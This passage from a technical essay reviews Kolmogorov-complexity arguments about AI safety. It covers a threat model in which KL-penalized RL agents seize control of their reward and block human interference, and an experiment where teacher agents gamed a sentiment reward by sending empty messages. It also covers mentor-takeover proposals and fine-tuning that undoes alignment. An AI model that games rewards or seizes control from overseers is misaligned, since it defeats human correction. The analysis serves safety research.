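The theorem applies to a budget of 20 nats only if all four terms together total at most 28.9 bits. In any ordinary programming language they total far more, since even printing a string twice takes 66 bits in Tromp's language. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a near-optimal policy fits into any budget in the table.

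But those budgets cover a single response or a short conversation, whereas the theorem concerns the agent's whole life. The smaller budget in the experiment was 10 nats for 256 tokens, or 0.039 nats per token. Suppose the four terms add up to 1,500 bits (1,040 nats). At 0.039 nats per token, an agent that could save up its budget would have enough to cover them after about 27,000 tokens. An agent that works on one task for days produces far more tokens than that, so the theorem gives its developers reason to worry if they set the penalty per token. Fixing 20 nats for the whole task would remove that worry, but it would also leave the agent little room to improve on its base model.

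Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the expected reward can rise, but it doesn't cover a simple plan for seizing control of the reward. In their model, a budget of K nats can raise the expected reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is about 4.5 for 10 nats. The model assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve, and such a plan would be an extreme outlier.

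Cohen and colleagues take the claim that high reward is harmful from earlier work, not from the theorem. That work argues that the surest way to get near-maximal reward may be to take control of the reward and prevent humans from interfering. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find such a policy. Its proof relies on a search through policies. No real computer could complete that search, and no real imitator has a program for it among its hypotheses.

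### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model from December 2023. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and was also the base policy. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

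A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. If the penalty was low, the agent ignored it after finding a profitable strategy, and if it was high, the agent never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a network whose total divergence over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed budget. Three agents had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10, but one of those four learned much less than the others, and the researchers discarded it.

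The agents with 20 nats learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Empty messages are also short, so more of them fit into a conversation, and these agents even switched from double to single spacing to make room for more. The first few empty messages used most of the allowed divergence, and further ones added almost nothing to it. The agents with 10 nats did the same less reliably.

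In paired comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agents in 89% of cases and over the 10-nat agents in 85%. Doubling the conversation's length with the same budget halved the average divergence per token, but the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

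They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents were further from human behavior than from the model that imitates it, and the theorem relies on this gap.

The experiment supports the claim that an imitator leaves noticeable probability on simple behavior that people rarely show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test the claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple because they maximize reward. Silence is simple whatever the goal is, and a two-line program can produce it. The experiment also had no unprecedented event that triggered a switch. Language models tend to continue patterns in their text, which could explain why silence added little divergence after a few repetitions, without invoking Kolmogorov complexity. Twenty nats were enough for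 silence, but the experiment doesn't show how many a language model would need to start planning.

Practice has also changed since 2024, when Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with such a penalty. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty remains part of a standard method for training reasoning models, but some researchers now recommend dropping it. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing it made relatively little difference to a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the penalty but regularly replaces the base model with the current one. This limits how fast the model drifts but not how far, so an agent could end up far from human behavior without the theorem's one-time switch.

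### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but changing the imitator. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its hypotheses, so a behavior keeps some probability as long as one hypothesis allows it. Their alternative, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), considers only the leading hypotheses about the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives them 30% and 70%, the imitator uses 30% and 40%, and asks the human to choose with the remaining 30% probability.

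If the true description of the human is among the leading hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so any KL limit is at least as strict as it would be with the human as the base policy. If the human would never do something, the imitator gives it a probability of zero, and no finite limit permits it.

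A parameter α controls how many hypotheses count as leading. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of w, it stays among them forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be much smaller than w. The price is the number of questions. Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step, and let A be the number of possible actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

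A × (24/w + 12)/α³.

The probability of asking therefore falls towards zero in the long run. But the constants that were harmless in the theorem about KL budgets are now in an exponent. If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits and α is a hundredth of w, the limit is more than 10^127, so the imitator could ask at every step for 10^127 steps. Changing to a machine on which the hypothesis is ten bits longer multiplies the limit by 2^40, or about a trillion.

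The actual number of questions can be far lower than the proven limit. In a toy example, the imitator learned how a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, using about half a million hypotheses and α = 10^-14. It asked about 487 questions on average over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a client's request, and no client left. If all hypotheses start with equal weight, the proven limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50. The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to approximate this imitator with a large language model. An ensemble of models might help, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible, because the ensemble could miss the hypothesis that matters.

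*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a more practical method with a similar aim. The method combines several models and either produces an output or abstains. Its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group, but it works only if the safe models' outputs overlap enough.

An agent has to ask its mentor some questions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, unless the mentor's behavior is learnable in a standard sense. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that in that case an agent can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while asking less and less often, if what it learns in one situation carries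 over to similar ones.

Readers of the forum post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* raised a different objection, that the plan works only until someone wants an AI system to do what no human could. People might reward a cure for malaria even if no human would have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method limits performance, and aim for systems that are "decently-superhuman" without being catastrophic.

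Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, let the agent maximize reward most of the time. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore expects that trying anything new would risk a large loss for little gain. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that the mentors, not the reward-seeking policy, are the first to cause any sufficiently simple new event.

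This proposal relies on the same property of simplicity priors that makes the KL penalty fail. One of the agent's hypotheses is that everything stays normal until E and the reward is −L afterwards. If describing that change takes Δ extra bits, an L of about 2^(Δ+1) is enough to make the agent hand over control, which is about two million for 20 bits. But the limit on the agent's shortfall contains a term that grows like L² × T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps, so it guarantees nothing until T exceeds L^6, or about 10^38. The agent may learn much faster, but the proof doesn't establish this.

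## Description length measured in trained networks

Many of the arguments so far depend on complexities that nobody can compute. Some researchers have replaced K with a computable code, such as a compression program, and measured real networks. These measurements contain no unknown constants. But the theorems about K do not automatically apply to the substitute, so a theorem may have predicted an experiment's result or only suggested the experiment.

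### Random inputs and simple outputs

By the coding theorem, random programs mostly print simple strings. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, looked for the same tendency in ordinary maps, such as the rules by which a strand of RNA folds into a shape. Let P(x) be the probability that a random input to a map f gives the output x. A short program can go through all the inputs, apply f, tabulate P(x), and assign each output a codeword of about −log P(x) bits. Anyone who knows f and the size n of the inputs can therefore describe x in that many bits, so

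P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n) + O(1)).

This is only half of the coding theorem. A probable output must be simple, but a simple output can be very improbable.

To get a formula they could test, Dingle and colleagues assumed that f is much simpler than a typical output, which lets them drop f and n from the condition. They also replaced K(x) with LZ(x), a measure that counts the distinct patterns a Lempel-Ziv compressor finds in x. The result is

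P(x) ≲ 2^(−a × LZ(x) − b).

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. The constant b resembles the additive constants in the theorems, but a multiplies the complexity, and no invariance theorem covers a multiplicative constant. Mostly, a corrects the compressor's scale. For example, RNA strands of 55 letters fold into about 10^13 shapes, so 43 bits are enough to identify any one of them, but the most complex shapes have an LZ of about 135. The value of a for this map is the ratio of these two numbers, 0.32. A modest number of samples is enough to set b.

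| Map | a | b | Effect of 10 more LZ bits on the bound | Share of outputs that receive half the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | 0.32 | 3.2 | 9 times lower | under 0.1% |
| Model of a biological clock | 0.31 | 1.0 | 9 times lower | 2% |
| Model of financial trading | 0.60 | −4.38 | 64 times lower | 0.6% |
| Rules for drawing plants | 0.13 | 2.41 | 2.5 times lower | 3% |

With the true K and a slope of 1, ten more bits would lower the bound by a factor of 1,024. Anyone who measures complexity with a compressor and then assumes a factor of two per bit can therefore greatly overstate the odds.

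The bound is fairly tight for the outputs that random inputs actually produce. In the clock model, most sampled outputs were within one or two orders of magnitude of it. But it is loose for many possible outputs. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) compares two shapes of a 15-letter RNA strand that have the same measured complexity, 21.4 bits, although one is about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer shape has several isolated bonds, which RNA seldom forms.

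They also explain why such outputs have a low total probability. One can describe an input by giving its output and its position among the inputs that lead to that output. If a simple output has few inputs, all of those inputs have short descriptions, and only a small fraction of all inputs have short descriptions. Outputs at least 10 bits below the bound therefore have a total probability of at most about 1 in 500, up to a constant factor.

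The LZ bound fails completely for some maps. Dingle and colleagues multiplied 32-bit inputs by a random 32 × 32 matrix of ones and minus ones and kept only the signs of the results. Some outputs were far more probable than others, but the more probable outputs were not the simpler ones. This map takes 1,024 bits to describe and its outputs have only 32 bits, so it violates the condition that the map f be much simpler than the output x. The bound also fails for maps that produce pseudorandom strings, which have low K but high LZ complexity. In very small systems, the bias toward simple outputs is much less clear.

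The condition on f matters for AI systems because a trained network, seen as a map from questions to answers, has millions or billions of weights and is usually far more complex than any one answer. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect the network's answers to be simple. The argument may apply instead to the map from a network's parameters to the function they compute.

### Two networks under the same bound

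Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied this second map in networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, so 128 bits describe its function completely, and there are 2^128 possible functions. They drew the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded the LZ complexity of each resulting function.

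The bias towards simple functions depended on σ, the typical size of the random weights. With σ = 1, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−LZ. The number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects cancelled out, and a random network was about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. With σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so much more numerous that nearly all random networks computed one.

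A small change in the slope therefore has a large effect. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.9K), functions 100 bits more complex would together be about a thousand (2^10) times as probable.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and choosing one at random gives predictions no better than chance. The networks with σ = 1 predicted the other 64 outputs much better than those with σ = 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. To predict the complexity of the functions that training would find, they multiplied the measured prior by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples. The predictions were close to the results of training from 1,000 random starting points.

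This is strong evidence that a bias towards simplicity helps small networks to generalize. The theorem suggested what to look for, but the successful prediction came from the measured prior. The bound could not predict the difference between the two kinds of network, because changing σ from 1 to 8 adds only a few bits to the description of the map. The version of the bound with the true K therefore covers both equally well. The networks differ in how close their simple functions come to the bound, which Mingard and colleagues had to measure.

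Their tests on larger problems were less complete because the systems were too big for the full calculation. For handwritten digits and small photographs, they instead estimated complexity from the density of the network's decision boundaries. As expected, larger weights and more layers led to more complex functions and worse generalization. They also suspect that recent progress in systems like GPT-4 owes much to biases from the training algorithm rather than the random starting point.

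The bias also depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) traces it to common components such as layer normalization and ReLUs (units that output zero for any negative input). In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues trained replacements for the ReLU and found that a preference for more complex functions worked better on tables of data, regression and some arithmetic tasks, while ReLUs were close to optimal for images.

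### When a longer description pays for itself

A theory of description length can make a real prediction if somebody first measures the lengths. Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds. It could use the background, which is easy to recognize but sometimes misleading, or the bird's anatomy, which takes more bits to describe but predicts the label better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, assume that training picks the model with the smallest total of

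L(model) + N × (extra bits per label),

where N is the number of training examples and L(model) is the length of the model's description. If the anatomical model is 2,000 bits longer but saves 0.1 bits per label, the network should switch to it at about 20,000 images.

An error in the description lengths causes an error in the predicted amount of data. An unknown constant of 300 bits would shift the switch by 3,000 images if the saving were 0.1 bits per label, and by 300,000 images if it were 0.001 bits.

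Marty and colleagues avoid the unknown constant by estimating L with a prequential code, which encodes each label using a model trained only on the earlier examples. The resulting length depends on the learning algorithm, which may already have some relevant knowledge built in. They tested the idea on handwritten digits with two extra clues, a color that partly predicted the label and a watermark from a bank of random patterns. The networks went through the same sequence of solutions as the ideal compressor.

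By this account, more data does not always make a network more robust. With enough examples, memorizing even a large set of watermarks becomes worthwhile, and the network then relies on them even though they may be useless on other data.

### A short solution that training missed

Developers could also make description length part of the training objective. In a two-part code, a sender transmits the network's weights, then the bits the receiver needs to correct the network's predictions. A prior over the weights determines the length of the first part. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) look for priors under which the shortest total length exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant, whatever the dataset.

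No finite transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can achieve this, because it can't run every program. Shaw and colleagues prove that a family of growing transformers can approach it. In their construction, a fixed set of weights acts as an interpreter for a Turing machine, and learned tokens placed before the input contain the program. Adding layers gives the program more time to run, and adding tokens gives it more memory. Under the prior, encoding a k-bit program takes about k bits plus a constant. A second theorem gives the same guarantee for a prior that standard gradient-based training can use, a mixture of bell curves shared by groups of weights.

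Shaw and colleagues caution that both guarantees are asymptotic and cover only the best possible weights, whether or not training finds them.

They tested this with parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They trained some transformers from random weights and built another by hand, using a compiler that turns programs into weights.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
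|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks fit the training data, but only the hand-built one worked on longer strings. Training from random weights on the same objective did not find it, even though its description is about 3,200 times shorter than that of the network training produced. If the objective is read as a simplicity prior, the odds are about 2^2,800,000 to 1 for the hand-built network over the trained one, a margin that no plausible choice of language could reverse.

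Shaw and colleagues found a possible reason in a simpler network. The hand-built solution used a prior with several narrow peaks, which gives weights a short description if they take only a few values. During training, the prior collapsed into a single broad peak.

The theorem guarantees that a good objective exists, but not that training will find a good solution. The experiment tested whether the failure came from the objective or the search, and the results suggest it was the search. Training did not find the better solution even though its description length was nearly three million bits shorter. Anyone who argues that training will produce a schemer because a schemer is the simplest model that fits the data therefore also needs an assumption about the search.

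A program's description length also depends on where the network stores it. Shaw and colleagues show that a practical code can come within a logarithmic term of the ideal if it restricts the precision of the prompt tokens, adjusts their number and reuses the same weights in every layer. For a million tokens, that term is only about 20 bits. But if the network stores the program in its ordinary layers, the number of weights the construction needs grows with the square of the program's length. A program of 10,000 bits would then need on the order of 100 million weights.

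*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that a special objective may be unnecessary, because minimizing the overall size of the weights is already a strong simplicity prior. Developers often penalize large weights already. But this result is also about a minimum, so it doesn't show how close training comes to it.

### Weights measured with tiny Turing machines

In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) introduce QuBD, which measures the complexity of the trained weights directly. They round each weight to, for example, 8 bits and collect all the first bits into one grid, all the second bits into another, and so on. They cut each grid into blocks of 4 × 4 bits and look up every distinct block in a table built by running huge numbers of tiny Turing machines. A block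 that many of the machines print counts as simple, in line with the coding theorem. For each distinct block in a grid, they add the logarithm of the number of times it occurs to its table value, and the sum of these results is the estimate for the grid.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues use the chain rule to estimate what the rounding leaves out:

K(weights) = K(rounded weights) + R + O(log(b × d)).

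Here d is the number of weights, b is their original precision in bits, and R is the complexity of the discarded bits given the rounded weights. For a billion 32-bit weights, the logarithm is about 35 bits, which is negligible. But R can be as large as 24 billion bits, three times the 8 billion bits that the rounded weights contain. R is largest when the rounded weights reveal nothing about the discarded bits. (The paper has this the wrong way round.)

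The larger problem with the table is the constant in the coding theorem. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, objects that this constant includes a description of a complicated decoding machine, which he puts at much more than 100 bits. The published estimates for short strings are below about 20 bits. The constant is therefore several times larger than the quantity being estimated, so the theorem doesn't show that the table measures K.

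Supporters of the method concede part of this. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) acknowledges that different Turing machines can give short strings different values, "or even different orders". *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) accepts that the constant remains, but reports that tables from machines with four and five internal states agree closely. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) replies that ordinary compressors have a comparable constant on short strings. This is a fair point against using gzip on 16 bits, but it doesn't make the table more accurate. In QuBD the error can recur for every distinct block. There are 65,536 possible blocks, so an error of 100 bits in each would add up to about 6.6 million bits.

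The measure also ignores the order of the blocks. A grid of a billion random bits contains 62.5 million blocks, and each of the 65,536 kinds appears about 950 times. Even if every table value were 100 bits, the estimate would be about 7 million bits, while the true complexity is about a billion bits. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues call a related problem saturation. Once every kind of block has appeared, only the counts can change, so the estimate becomes a measure of how unevenly the blocks are distributed among the kinds.

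The true K may move in the opposite direction. Developers normally generate a network's starting weights with a pseudorandom generator, so a short program and a seed describe them completely, and their K is perhaps a few thousand bits. Training then adds information from the data, and K can hardly fall from there. QuBD starts high because it does not capture the structure in pseudorandom weights, and it falls as training creates regularities that it does capture. Vitányi accepts ordinary compressors as a substitute for K on natural data, but only if the data contain no hidden mathematical structure like that of the digits of π, and pseudorandom starting weights have that kind of structure.

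QuBD, used as a measure of visible regularity, fell in small networks trained to recognize clothing as the amount of training data and the accuracy increased. In the largest of these networks, it fell to about 5% of its starting value. It rose again when a network began to overfit. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, it kept falling after the loss had levelled off.

Another test used grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples long before it learns the general rule. The network fit its training data within a few epochs (passes through the data) and generalized after about 1,000. QuBD stayed high until the network generalized, then fell, so it gave no advance warning.

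The regularity was concentrated in the leading bits of the weights. In five image-recognition networks, only about the top five bits showed a clear reduction, and rounding the weights to between four and six bits reduced accuracy only slightly. Developers could therefore use QuBD to decide how far to compress a network. Gzip did not track learning in the same way, but it compressed the raw weights, whose lowest bits are nearly random, so the comparison doesn't show whether QuBD tracked learning because it uses Turing machines or because it separates the bits.

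Algorithmic information theory inspired this measure, but it did not predict these results. The theorem with the logarithmic error is about the true K of the rounded weights, which the experiments do not measure.

### A logarithm with a measurable coefficient

In one recent theory, the logarithmic term is the quantity of interest rather than an error term. Classically, describing a model with d parameters that fits n examples takes about (d/2) log n bits, because more data determine each parameter more precisely. Neural networks need fewer bits because many different settings of their parameters do nearly the same thing. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for such models, replaces d/2 with the local learning coefficient, λ. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that neural networks have a two-part code whose extra length is governed by λ in the limit of large n.

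Suppose a network has a million parameters and a million training examples, so that log n is about 20. The classical formula gives 10 million bits. If λ is 5,000, the new formula gives 100,000 bits. Constants of a few hundred bits would not change this comparison.

The theorem predicts that real networks with a smaller λ are easier to compress. The paper investigates this by comparing estimates of λ with the results of practical compression methods. But the theorem holds only for large n, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular method compresses nearly as well as the code in the proof.

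### Why fine-tuning may undo alignment

A little further training can often remove the safety behavior trained into a language model. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain this in terms of compression. A model's training loss is the number of bits per token it needs to encode the text, so they treat the model as a compressor of all its training data. They claim that further fine-tuning worsens the fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. A model is trained on far more pretraining data, mostly ordinary text, than alignment data, so the alignment would suffer most. They compare the datasets to springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

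One can derive the inverse proportion in a few lines. Let L₁ be the bits per token on N₁ tokens of pretraining data, and L₂ the bits per token on N₂ tokens of alignment data. Suppose the model has minimized the total, N₁L₁ + N₂L₂. At a minimum, a small change in the weights leaves the total unchanged to first order, so

N₁ ΔL₁ = −N₂ ΔL₂.

With a trillion pretraining tokens and ten million alignment tokens, a fit to the alignment data that is worse by 0.1 bits per token corresponds to a fit to the pretraining data that is better by only a millionth of a bit per token.

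Ji and colleagues use a more elaborate model. They arrange all possible responses in a tree that branches at every token, and encode them with a Huffman code, which gives frequent responses short codewords. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- There are only two kinds of token.
- A larger model learns a deeper part of the tree, and learns that part perfectly.
- The model fits all the data together, weighted by the size of each dataset, whatever order it saw them in.
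- The datasets are separate and have independent distributions.
- The probabilities within each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common responses and many rare ones.
- The new dataset is much smaller than the alignment data, which are much smaller than the pretraining data.

They conclude that both fits get worse, and that the alignment data's fit does so faster by a factor proportional to N₁/N₂.

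The direction of these changes is doubtful. If the new data contain only responses that are already in the tree, Ji and colleagues' formula for the combined data gives the equation above, in which one fit improves while the other worsens. If the new data contain only new responses, every old response loses the same share of its probability, and both fits worsen by the same amount regardless of dataset size. For both to worsen in inverse proportion to dataset size, the new data would have to overlap with the old in a particular way. The printed definitions also conflict. The theorem's measure is a constant minus the compression rate, so an increase should mean better compression, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as worse compression.

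The third assumption is also unrealistic. Developers train on the alignment data last, and nothing in that step keeps the model at the minimum for both datasets together.

In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on the responses of later ones, and later versions on the responses of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets and three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The differences ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.1. However, the two directions use different texts, and the earlier versions' responses may simply be easier to predict.

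The second experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Performance fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Models that had seen more good examples started higher but fell faster and ended up worse. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a rebound towards the pretrained model. But the result conflicts with the simplest reading of their law, in which a larger alignment dataset should behave like a stiffer spring and change less.

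They repeated the second experiment on models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and on versions of one small model pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The initial fall was steeper for larger models and for more pretraining data. The direction of the pretraining effect fits the theorem, since more pretraining data increases N₁/N₂. The theorem didn't predict the effect of model size, which doesn't appear in its formula. The experiments scored the models' behavior, so they didn't test the inverse proportion itself, which would require measuring how the fit to both datasets changes as their sizes vary.

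The theorem therefore motivated these experiments, but few of the predictions they tested follow from it. Ji and colleagues say their main theoretical limitation is the Pareto assumption, and they did not follow models through all of pretraining and alignment. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that small amounts of fine-tuning can quickly undo alignment. Ji and colleagues mention removing harmful material from the pretraining data as one remedy, so that a model that reverts has less harmful behavior to revert to, but they consider this expensive.
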